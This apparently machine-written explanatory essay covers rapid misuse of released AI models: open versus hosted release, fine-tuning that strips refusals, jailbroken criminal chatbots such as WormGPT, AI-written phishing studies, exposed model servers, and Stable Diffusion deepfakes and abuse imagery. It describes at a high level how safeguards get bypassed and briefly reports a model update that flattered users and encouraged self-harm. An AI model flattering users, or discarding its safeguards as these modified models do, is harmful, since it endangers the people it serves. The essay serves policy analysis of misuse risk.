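# Rapid misuse of beneficial AI systems after their release

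## What it means to release an AI system

A developer releases an AI system when it lets people outside the company use it. Most releases serve ordinary purposes such as writing, drawing, programming or research. Some people then use the same systems for spam, fraud, abuse or attacks on computers, occasionally within days of release. Since 2019, reports have concerned the use of text generators for spam, image generators for sexual images of people without their consent, voice generators for fraud, and security tools for break-ins. Some of these reports describe harm to actual victims, while others describe fears or online boasts.

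How fast misuse follows, and whether the developer can do anything about it, depends largely on what the developer handed over.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A modern AI system is built around a model, which consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by a large international group of experts. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and this difference in cost causes much of the trouble with publishing them.

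Fine-tuning is further training that changes what an existing model does. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training. A law firm can fine-tune a general model to draft contracts, and speakers of a small language can fine-tune one to work better in that language.

Refusals come from training as well. Developers give the model harmful requests, people rate its answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. A chatbot trained this way will usually decline to help plan a burglary. But a refusal is only a tendency, spread through the weights along with everything else the model has learned, and a determined user can sometimes get around it. In late 2025, an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten attempts. Someone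 who has the weights can also remove the tendency by fine-tuning. The result is a modified model, meaning a copy of a released model that someone else has altered, here usually to remove its refusals.

Developers add safeguards outside the model. Filters check requests and answers, monitoring detects suspicious patterns, and staff ban accounts. These safeguards run on the provider's computers, so they protect only a model that runs there too.

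### Forms of release

The usual labels for AI releases, "open" and "closed", are too coarse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the company can use to systems that anyone can download in full. Four forms of release matter most for misuse because they leave the developer with very different powers afterward.

| Form of release | See misuse? | Ban a user? | Repair a safeguard? | Withdraw the system? |
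|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited partners, on the developer's computers | Yes, with few users to watch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted model | Yes, in part | Yes, though the person may come back | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| Open-weight model | No | No | Only in new versions | No |
| Open-source tool built on a model | Only the provider of a hosted model can | Only that provider can | The provider can, on its side | The tool, no; access to a hosted model, yes |

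When a developer releases a model to limited partners, it picks the users, often security firms or researchers, and gives them access through an interface it controls. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes such an interface as letting the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. If the partners receive the model's weights, the developer loses much of this control and has to rely on their promises and their security. Limited access is often the first step of a staged release, in which a developer gives access to more people, or to stronger versions, while watching for misuse.

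A hosted model, such as ChatGPT, runs only on its provider's computers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes on its *Threat Intelligence* page how staff look for suspicious activity, investigate it, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the filters. The company analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those for which it had enough detail to study the attackers' techniques.

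Providers can also repair or withdraw a hosted model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). On June 12, 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, and it announced their return on June 30, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

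Hosted models can still be misused. A banned user may have other accounts or may steal one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how criminals stole a company's access key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. A provider also sees only the activity on its own models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious actors may use different models at different points in one operation.

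*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) lists the abilities a developer loses when it releases an open-weight model: detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses appear, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. The loss is permanent. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

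A few weaker controls remain. Sites that host models can delist one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier for casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere. A developer can publish a better version, but users don't have to switch to it. The developer can also forbid certain uses in the license. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this as a sign of how hard such terms are to enforce.

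An open-source tool built on a model is ordinary software that anyone may download, and it often contains no weights. It passes tasks to a model and acts on the answers, for instance by running other programs. The tool's author cannot see who runs it or recall it. If the model is hosted, its provider can notice the requests and ban the account, but nobody can do this when the user runs an open-weight model on a private machine. Anthropic reports that freely available attack tools now give anyone who downloads them much of the automation that it had linked to a suspected state-sponsored group in November 2025.

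### Why developers cannot leave the harmful part out

Many AI abilities are dual use, meaning that people can use them for both helpful and harmful ends. Developers therefore cannot build systems that have these abilities and can only do good things.

A bank might want a model that writes clear, polite emails telling customers about a problem with their account and asking them to follow a link. A fraudster wants the same email. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the malicious part of a phishing email is the web page or attachment behind it, which the model never sees. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes accounts that fit this argument well. Fraud networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and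 Nigeria, had used ChatGPT for impersonation, but also for scripts, translation and keeping up conversations with victims, most of which resembles a call center's everyday work.

Casper and colleagues find that removing harmful material from the training data can give lasting protection when developers remove a whole field of technical knowledge, such as the biology most relevant to weapons. It does much less against simple behavior like writing offensive text. They regard it as an open question whether it can work where harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined, as in attacking and defending computers. Clear writing is an extreme case, because the same skill serves both harmful and useful purposes.

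The argument has limits, which Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede. Some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and a model can refuse to produce it without losing anything of value. Dual use also weakens refusals much more than it weakens monitoring. A provider learns almost nothing from one email but a lot from several hundred from the same account, each in the name of a different bank. Monitoring is therefore often the most useful safeguard for dual-use skills, and an open release gives it up.

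### From release to harm

A release harms nobody by itself. Someone has to obtain the system, remove or avoid its safeguards, package it so that others can use it easily, and then use it on victims. One person may do all of this, or different people may each do a part. A fraudster working alone can skip the packaging.

Turning a model's output into harm takes more work than it may seem. A fraudster who uses a model to write a perfect fraudulent email still needs a list of addresses, a fake website and a bank account to receive the money. Getting each of these takes effort and gives banks, email providers and police a chance to step in. In the cases OpenAI has investigated, malicious actors typically combined AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

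With open weights, only one person has to succeed in removing a model's safeguards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who don't modify the weights to organizations with resources comparable to the developer's. The framework comes from the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself, so it is unlikely to reflect hostility to open release. Tse and colleagues argue that the groups matter more in combination than separately, because a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run.

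A few people are enough to make a modified model available to everyone. gpt-oss-120b is downloaded about 3 million times a month, which certainly represents fewer than 3 million people. But if it were 3 million people, and one in a million had both the skill and the wish to publish a modified model, three would appear every month, and everyone else would need only a link. With a hosted model, by contrast, once the provider learns of a trick that gets past the refusals, it can often block it for all users.

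Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. This count doesn't measure how much the models are used, and some of the demand is innocent, since refusals also get in the way of novelists and security researchers. For images, Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

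The size of the largest models offers some protection against misuse for now. They need expensive hardware and expertise to run, let alone to fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most advanced open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. It is hard to say how long this will last, since someone who owns the hardware could sell access to people who don't.

### What openness is good for

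Given all this, it may seem strange that anyone publishes weights. There are good reasons to, and they are practical ones.

Open-weight models can protect privacy. A hospital, for example, can run one on its own computers, so no patient's record leaves the building. They can also cost less. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Anthropic's hosted Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28. Attackers benefit from the lower price too. People can adapt open weights to needs that no large company finds profitable to serve, such as a minority language or a specialized profession. Some safety research requires the weights because it examines what happens inside the model. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 let independent researchers do such work on a model close to the most capable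 of its day.

Open weights also make users less dependent on the provider. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for more than two weeks in June 2026 because of a dispute they had no part in. No government order could have taken an open-weight model off their machines in that way. AISI counts it among the real benefits of open weights that users get a dependable base the provider cannot change or discontinue. For the same reason, a dangerous open-weight model cannot be recalled.

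Against these benefits stands a release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what would have happened without it.

### What counts as evidence of harm

Claims about misuse rest on evidence of very unequal strength, and news coverage often runs it together.

A laboratory demonstration shows that someone could do harm with a system. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, reporters got popular chatbots to write phishing emails and tested simulated ones on older volunteers, including a retired accountant in California who clicked on the link. This is decent evidence that the emails persuade people, but nobody lost money, and the test could not show how many criminals use chatbots this way. AISI measures hacking ability on simulated networks, which it cautions lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected real network.

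Criminals' talk about a tool shows that they are interested in it. A forum post announcing that a new tool breaks into computers in minutes may be true, but its author may also be selling something or showing off. Anthropic distinguishes claims from established facts in its account of one group of thieves. It states as fact that they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, but writes only that they "claimed" they could control the electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

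Harm is confirmed when somebody has established that real victims suffered a loss. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a public monitor that draws a similar line between an incident, where harm has occurred, and a hazard, where it might. The monitor classed the events in OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) as an incident, with the explanation that the attacks had already happened and harmed people. Software writes these explanations, so the label is only a starting point for checking whether harm occurred.

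Confirming that someone was a victim does not show which AI system the criminal used, if any. Americans aged 60 and older lost at least $4.9 billion to online fraud in a single year, according to FBI figures cited by Reuters. The FBI says generative AI has made phishing much worse, but the total does not separate fraud that used AI from fraud that did not. Providers of hosted models can search their own records and publish what they find, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Nobody keeps such records for an open-weight model running on a private computer. Publicly confirmed cases therefore overrepresent hosted models, and a lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

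## Language models used for spam and phishing

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse, so it published the weights in stages. It released a small version with 124 million weights in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

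### What OpenAI could see

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse during those nine months. Staff read websites and anonymous forums where people had earlier spread disinformation or organized hate campaigns. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was doing it. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Some discussed using the model for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), but OpenAI found no code for either. In November it reported "minimal evidence of misuse."

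This kind of monitoring only catches people who make their plans in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that criminal groups and state hackers are much harder to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. OpenAI also had no record of what people did with the versions it had published.

OpenAI could not search the internet for GPT-2's writing, because its detector would have wrongly flagged too much human text. The detector distinguished the model's text from human text with about 95% accuracy. If one message in a thousand came from GPT-2 and the detector misclassified 5% of both human and GPT-2 text, then out of 100,000 messages it would catch 95 of the 100 that GPT-2 wrote and wrongly flag 4,995 that people wrote. OpenAI had decent evidence that amateurs were not rushing to misuse GPT-2, but very little evidence about anyone else.

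GPT-2 could already do some of what OpenAI feared. Researchers at Cornell University picked fake news stories from the output of the two largest versions, and readers rated them about as credible as real *New York Times* articles. But getting convincing messages out of GPT-2 reliably, without a person checking them, was still difficult, and this probably protected the public more than the staged release did. Solaiman and colleagues expected that an easy-to-use interface would one day let unskilled attackers use such models, though they could not say when.

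They also doubted that withholding the full model would work for much longer, because others could build their own. A group of students had already published a similar model, partly to show that this could be done. The staged release started an argument among researchers that continued into 2023, when Solaiman noted that some still recommended the approach.

### From GPT-J to WormGPT

In 2021 the volunteer research group EleutherAI published GPT-J, an open-weight model with about six billion parameters and few license restrictions. Criminals seem to have taken little public interest in it for two years. According to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, ChatGPT's release in late 2022 changed this. Users immediately began getting around ChatGPT's refusals, and some had it write phishing emails. This became harder as OpenAI improved the safeguards, and some of these users turned to GPT-J,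 which had no provider adding safeguards.

In June 2023 a seller began offering access to WormGPT, a chatbot he had made by fine-tuning EleutherAI's GPT-J on criminal material. He charged between $70 and $5,600. Two months later the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that the seller was a 23-year-old man in Portugal. The man then deleted his sales channel and blamed the attention. EleutherAI played no part in WormGPT, and GPT-J remained available for others to use.

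Other sellers took over the name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* covers two later products that the security firm Cato Networks examined. Both sellers had adapted existing models. One product, advertised on a criminal forum in October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The other appeared there in February 2025 and ran on Grok, the hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Subscriptions to such products typically cost €60 to €100 a month.

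| Model underneath | Available from | Criminal product on sale | Lag | Could the developer shut the product off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (open-weight) | 2021 | June 2023 | About two years | No |
| Mixtral (open-weight) | December 2023 | October 2024 | About ten months | No |
| Grok (hosted) | Late 2024, for use in other people's software | February 2025 | A few months | Yes, by cutting off the seller's access |

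xAI's power to stop the Grok product was real but limited. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks told The Record that the company could in theory recognize the seller's instructions in its traffic and revoke the access keys, but he expected a cat-and-mouse game. Mistral AI had no equivalent option for Mixtral. Neither company answered The Record's questions.

The lags get shorter down the table, but they are a poor measure of how fast criminals can adapt a model. The dates on the right only show when researchers first noticed an advertisement, and most of GPT-J's two years passed before criminals had seen from ChatGPT what a chatbot could do for them. WormGPT appeared about seven months after ChatGPT's launch. This matters for staged release, because a quiet period after release may only mean that nobody has thought of a use yet. A developer who had watched GPT-J for nine months, as OpenAI watched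 GPT-2, would have found nothing and might have concluded that the model was safe.

It is unclear how much harm these products did. Advertisements and prices are evidence only of a market. Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos told Scientific American that scammers often scam would-be scammers, many of whom are teenagers running tools they don't understand. The magazine also looked into a newer criminal chatbot that security blogs had described in alarming terms. Its maker had sold at least 13 subscriptions, but an analyst who monitors criminal forums had seen no discussion of anyone using it.

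### How much malicious email comes from a model

The number of criminal chatbots is a poor measure of how much machine-written text reaches people, because spammers can also use ordinary chatbots. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago instead examined the emails, working with the security company Barracuda, which had hundreds of thousands of malicious and unwanted emails from February 2022 to April 2025.

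Nobody can say for certain whether a given email came from a model, but researchers could safely assume that people wrote nearly all emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that this assumption let its researchers measure their detectors' false alarms. If a detector flags 1% of the old emails and 50% of the new ones, false alarms can't explain much of the difference. A method like this works well once machine-written messages are common, though OpenAI's 2019 detector would have been nearly useless for finding rare ones.

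By April 2025, language models had written about 51% of spam and about 14% of the emails used in business email compromise. In this targeted fraud, the criminal typically emails a senior person in a company, such as the chief financial officer, to ask for a money transfer. DIGIT reports that the share in spam rose continually until early 2024, jumped sharply in March 2024, and fluctuated from July onward.

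Several possible errors could make these figures too high or too low. The old emails are a fair baseline only if human writing has stayed the same, and people who read a lot of chatbot text may have started to write like chatbots. A detector can also miss machine-written text that somebody has edited. The sample contains emails that Barracuda caught, mostly sent to people in countries where English is widely spoken, so the shares may differ elsewhere or in the emails that got through. As CybersecAsia notes, the researchers saw only the finished text, not how anyone had produced it. A fraudster who wrote his own email and had a chatbot correct the grammar may look the same as one who had the chatbot write everything. For the same reason, the researchers also cannot tell whether the text came from a hosted model or an open-weight one, so nobody can trace these emails to a particular release.

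Hidden text also makes it harder to measure phishing by its wording. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026), which covers 3.8 million phishing emails reported between June 2025 and June 2026, notes that attackers routinely pad their emails with invisible text to get past filters. The researchers removed this text before their analysis. If it is left in, a detector's results depend partly on words that victims never saw.

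Other estimates are much higher. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on machine-written phishing, repeats a figure of 82% from KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training. Barracuda also has a commercial interest because it sells email security, but it worked with academic partners and stated how it measured false alarms, so its study deserves more weight.

### Why spam changed first

The gap between 51% and 14% makes sense because the two kinds of criminal face different obstacles. A spammer makes money from a tiny fraction of an enormous number of emails, and the main obstacle is the spam filter, which easily recognizes a message sent in thousands of identical copies. A model can reword the message a thousand times in a few minutes, and it hardly matters if fifty of the versions are clumsy. The Barracuda data contain sets of emails reworded in this way, and the company thinks attackers are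 testing which wording works best.

A criminal who wants a company's finance chief to send $200,000 must first find out who approves payments, which supplier is waiting for money and how the chief executive writes. The email may then be three sentences long, so a language model saves him a few minutes of typing. One wrong detail can alert the whole company.

Machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than those people wrote, but they conveyed no more urgency. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails rather than to change their strategy. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors behind the study, sees nothing to worry about as long as the spam remains text, but would be concerned about cloned voices.

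It is unclear whether language models will eventually change targeted fraud as well. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) describes how attackers have traditionally had to choose between sending everyone the same email, which takes little effort but mostly fails, and researching each victim to write a personal one, which works well but takes a lot of time. If a model can do the research and the writing, attackers can send personal emails to many people without spending that time.

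### Phishing experiments

Two studies tested phishing with language models by sending emails to real people and counting how many clicked on the link. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen et al., 2026) recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who believed they had signed up for a study of marketing emails. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) was conducted with a German university that was running phishing training for its 7,741 employees.

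| Type of email | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalized by a model | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalized by a model, with human help | 56% | not tested |
| Personalized by people | 54% | 24.2% |

In both experiments, personalized emails did much better than generic ones. In the larger experiment, generic emails written by a model did about as badly as those written by a person, so fluent writing alone did not help the attacker.

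The experiments conflict on whether models are now as effective as people. Heiding and colleagues found no difference, but with only about 25 people per group, a result of 54% could easily be off by 20 points in either direction. They also used some of the best hosted models of 2024. Czybik and colleagues used open-weight models small enough to run on a single graphics card, and people clearly outperformed them, although the human result rests on 99 emails by one experienced researcher. Stronger models would probably have narrowed the gap. In a small side trial, ChatGPT put together better profiles of the targets than the local models did.

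The larger experiment probably also overstates the effect of personalization. A model needs information about someone to personalize an email, so the personalized emails all went to employees with some public information online, while most of the generic emails went to employees with none. Employees with public information seem to click more in general. In one subgroup of about a hundred such employees, 7.6% clicked on the generic email from a model, twice the overall rate. A comparison of similar employees would still favor personalization, but by less than the near-tripling that Czybik and colleagues report. More information didn't make the emails more effective. The people with the most material online were the least likely to click, perhaps because the models turned long profiles into vaguer emails.

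The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. Real criminals don't do that, so the experiment may understate how many people would click. On the other hand, the researchers had arranged for the spam filter to let their emails through. This may not have mattered much, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when they tested it. Victims who clicked would also still have to enter a password before they lost anything.

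The costs matter more than the click rates. An email cost about three cents with the models, while the human writer took seven minutes, which cost $2.33 at a wage of $20 an hour. Divided by the click rates, these costs come to about 30 cents per click for the models and nearly $10 for the human. So an attacker can use a model that is less than half as persuasive as a skilled person and still pay far less per click. Heiding and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their own economic model, in which automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

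Their results are also encouraging for defenders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models the researchers had used to write phishing emails, detected 97% of the phishing emails in a set of 381 and flagged no legitimate ones. Writing a convincing fraud and spotting one are closely related abilities, and a defender can check every incoming email.

### What the 2026 figures add

Criminals don't yet appear to be sending much personalized phishing, despite its apparent low cost. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares phishing emails that a model wrote from people's social media posts with real ones that companies had reported since September 2023. Of 6,000 real emails, the researchers classed 3,937 as targeted, but only 8.6% of these met their standard for personalization, a smaller share than among the model's emails. Language models classified the emails and humans checked 200 of them,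 so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is very wide.

Breach statistics also don't show that phishing has become more successful. According to CIO Dive, the 2025 edition of Verizon's large annual study of data breaches found that machine-written text in malicious emails had doubled in a year, while the rate of successful phishing breaches stayed stable. Decarne, who writes for the email security company Mimecast, reports in *Findings from the 2026 Verizon DBIR that should shape your defenses* that the 2026 edition also found no measurable rise in success. Decarne thinks the effect is merely delayed. It may be, but this is the second year in a row without it. Even if the success rate is stable, the number of victims rises when attackers send more emails.

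*2026* (2026), published in December by Proofpoint, another email security company, describes attackers' actual use of AI as "much sloppier" than the warnings suggest. Proofpoint would benefit commercially from saying the opposite, which makes the judgment more believable.

The most likely explanation is that criminals don't need anything better than generic phishing, which already makes money. Collecting and moving stolen funds limits many of them more than writing the messages does. That could change quickly if someone sold a convenient tool for personalized phishing, because the experiments show that the models are good enough.

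### Open models on exposed servers

Studies of emails can't show where criminals run their models. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys instead spent 293 days scanning the internet for computers running Ollama, a free program that lets people use open-weight models on their own hardware. Normally only the owner can reach a model run this way, but some owners had left theirs open to anyone. Reuters reported the results in January 2026.

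SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 computers in 130 countries. An attacker could rely on fewer, since the scanners saw 36% of them only once. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Many ran versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma, which their developers had published for general use.

The owner of an open server may have set it up for a harmful purpose, or a stranger may find it and use it for spam at the owner's expense. To look for servers set up for harm, the researchers read the standing instructions that some servers disclosed, which tell a model how to behave. They could see these for roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of the visible instructions could enable harmful activity, according to a Reuters story reprinted by Carrier Management. That is just under 2% of all the models observed, but the true share could be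 higher because the researchers couldn't see the instructions for the other three quarters. On at least 201 computers, they found standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards.

The scan shows what these servers could do, but the researchers did not see the requests people sent, the text that came back or where it went. Someone who instructs a model to answer without restrictions is not necessarily a criminal. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal," and he may well be right, but the published figures don't identify any victims. Identifying one would take further evidence, such as a fraudulent email that investigators could trace to a particular server.

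The developers of the models can do little about this. Meta declined to answer a question about its responsibility for later abuse and pointed to the safety tools and guidance it offers to people who build on Llama. Microsoft said it tests its open models before release for the risks of running on exposed servers and watches for new patterns of misuse. Cloud companies have more power because they can switch off servers in their own data centers, and the largest of them hosted about a third of the computers. About another third were on home and telecom networks, where often only the owner can turn the model off.

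## Stable Diffusion and sexual images made without consent

The evidence of harm is much stronger for image generators than for text generators. A sexual image of a real person can do harm as soon as somebody shares it, even if every viewer knows it is fake. A fraudulent email does harm only if someone believes it, and a spam filter or bank can stop the fraud first. Investigators also have to trace the email to a theft, whereas they can see the harm in the image itself.

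### The release in August 2022

Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model that makes images from written descriptions. The company Stability AI developed it with the AI company Runway and an academic research group, and released the weights to the public on August 22, 2022. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI said it hoped people would use the model ethically and legally and build a "happier, more communicative, and creative future." Running the model required about seven gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer already had.

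Stable Diffusion's license allowed commercial use and made users responsible for staying within ethical and legal limits. Forbidden uses included breaking the law, generating false information and discriminating against people (Willison, 2022). Anyone who shared the model had to include the license. Like Meta's ban on military use, these terms were hard to enforce.

Misuse of Stable Diffusion began before its public release. One to two weeks earlier, Stability AI had given the model to just over a thousand researchers. During this stage, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked the filters that OpenAI's hosted DALL-E 2 used to block images of public figures, and quoted a warning about fakes. The weights then leaked, and users of the forum 4chan made nude images with them, as ActuIA reports. In the week of the public release,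 TechCrunch described discussions on 4chan devoted to nude images of celebrities.

### A filter on the user's own computer

Stability AI released the software with a safeguard, a filter that removed images the user might not want. The filter was on by default, but the company told users that they could readily adjust its settings.

This kind of filter is a separate program that checks finished images, and someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home can choose not to run it. The filter therefore could not stop anyone who wanted nude images, though it did help people who wanted to avoid them, such as a teacher using the model on a classroom screen.

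Even a filter that users could not switch off would have had trouble identifying images made without consent. Software can recognize nudity fairly well, but it cannot tell from a picture whether the woman in it exists or has agreed to appear. The provider of a hosted model can refuse to make any sexual images or refuse to depict real people, but both rules are crude and block some legitimate art and satire.

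### Small files that depict particular people

In 2022 Stable Diffusion could depict famous people, because its training data contained many pictures of them, but not a user's classmate or neighbor. Fine-tuning removed this limit, and a technique called low-rank adaptation greatly reduced the computing power needed for it.

The technique leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional numbers. Suppose one part of a model is a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a million numbers in all. The technique trains two narrow tables, one with 1,000 rows and 8 columns and the other with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. The software multiplies them together to get a table of the original size, which it adds to the original weights. The two narrow tables contain only 16,000 numbers, so training them takes little computing power and they fit into a small file. People use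 such files to teach a model a style of drawing or the look of a product, but the files can also teach it one person's face.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how common this had become. The researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public records of a popular site for sharing image models. They found 34,439 model variants that uploaders had labeled as depicting a celebrity. Users downloaded these variants 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four fifths were small add-on files of the kind described above. The first appeared in November 2022, less than three months after the release of Stable Diffusion, and by December 2024 people were adding almost 2,400 a month.

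The researchers examined a smaller set of variants by hand, covering two sites and two families of models. Of 2,083 variants made to depict real people, 96% depicted women. Not all of the women were famous. One person whom an uploader labeled a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Making an add-on takes a small collection of photographs, about 15 minutes and a powerful home computer. Using one takes hardly any skill. Only 2,804 people had uploaded the 34,439 variants, and each person's uploads were downloaded about 5,300 times on average. One person had uploaded 975 variants, which would account for more than 400,000 downloads if they were downloaded as often as the average variant. Money was probably not the main motive, since tips for all of the variants came to about $1,500.

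People made fake nude images with photo-editing software long before Stable Diffusion, but each image took time and some skill. Once one person has made an add-on file for Stable Diffusion, thousands of others can use it to make as many images as they like.

The study is weaker evidence about how many sexual images people made. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and relied on names, labels and descriptions. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity variants "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude." These figures may well understate the intent, because the site's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave uploaders a reason to choose their words carefully. A download doesn't show what the person did next, and some people surely made harmless pictures of a favorite actor. But the researchers could count only public files, not those exchanged in private groups.

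The site could have done more. Its rules applied to the pictures people displayed there, so an uploader could follow them by advertising a variant with non-sexual pictures. It was much stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child abuse imagery, and the researchers found no variants there made to depict minors photorealistically. Hugging Face, a large general site for sharing AI models, prohibited content that depicted people without their consent, but still hosted almost 200 variants for making it.

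### Counts of AI-made child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed. It began monitoring AI-made images in early 2023, a few months after Stable Diffusion came out. Its analysts judge whether each image is illegal. Under UK law, an AI-made image counts as a photograph if people cannot distinguish it from one.

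| Period | What the IWF counted | Realistic AI-made items |
|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | Images from a single forum | 2,562 |
| 2024 | Images and videos | About 7,000, nearly all of them images |
| 2025 | Images and videos | 8,029, including 3,440 videos |
| January to June 2026 | Images only | 6,310 |

The 2023 figure comes from the IWF's first report on the subject, for which analysts assessed about 11,000 images from one dark web forum. The 2024 figure is calculated from the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which puts the 2025 total 14% above the previous year's. The latest count comes from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, which compares it with 4,512 images in all of 2025. The IWF's annual figures give 4,586 for that year, a negligible difference.

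The growth has been uneven. Analysts found 13 AI-made videos in 2024, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, so the number of videos rose by more in 2025 than the combined total of images and videos did. If the charity counted in the same way in both years, the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 and then rose sharply in 2026. Such swings are unsurprising, since the counts depend on where analysts look and one offender may publish many images of the same child. The number of separate reports containing this material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

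AI-made images were still only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF acted on in 2025, but they still do harm. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes subscription sites with models that analysts could recognize as based on known victims, so children who had already been abused became the subject of new images.

Children also report such images themselves. In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves removed received 420 reports of images they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

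The harm to victims is certain, but we cannot tell from these counts how much of the abuse is due to Stable Diffusion, because analysts usually cannot identify which model made an image. Bengio and colleagues found that modified open-weight models are the most common tools, so Stable Diffusion and its relatives probably account for a large share.

### Why later versions did not replace the first

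Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. LAION, the organization that compiled the list, had warned that it could not entirely exclude harmful content. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 entries in the list suspected of being child sexual abuse material. Outside organizations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

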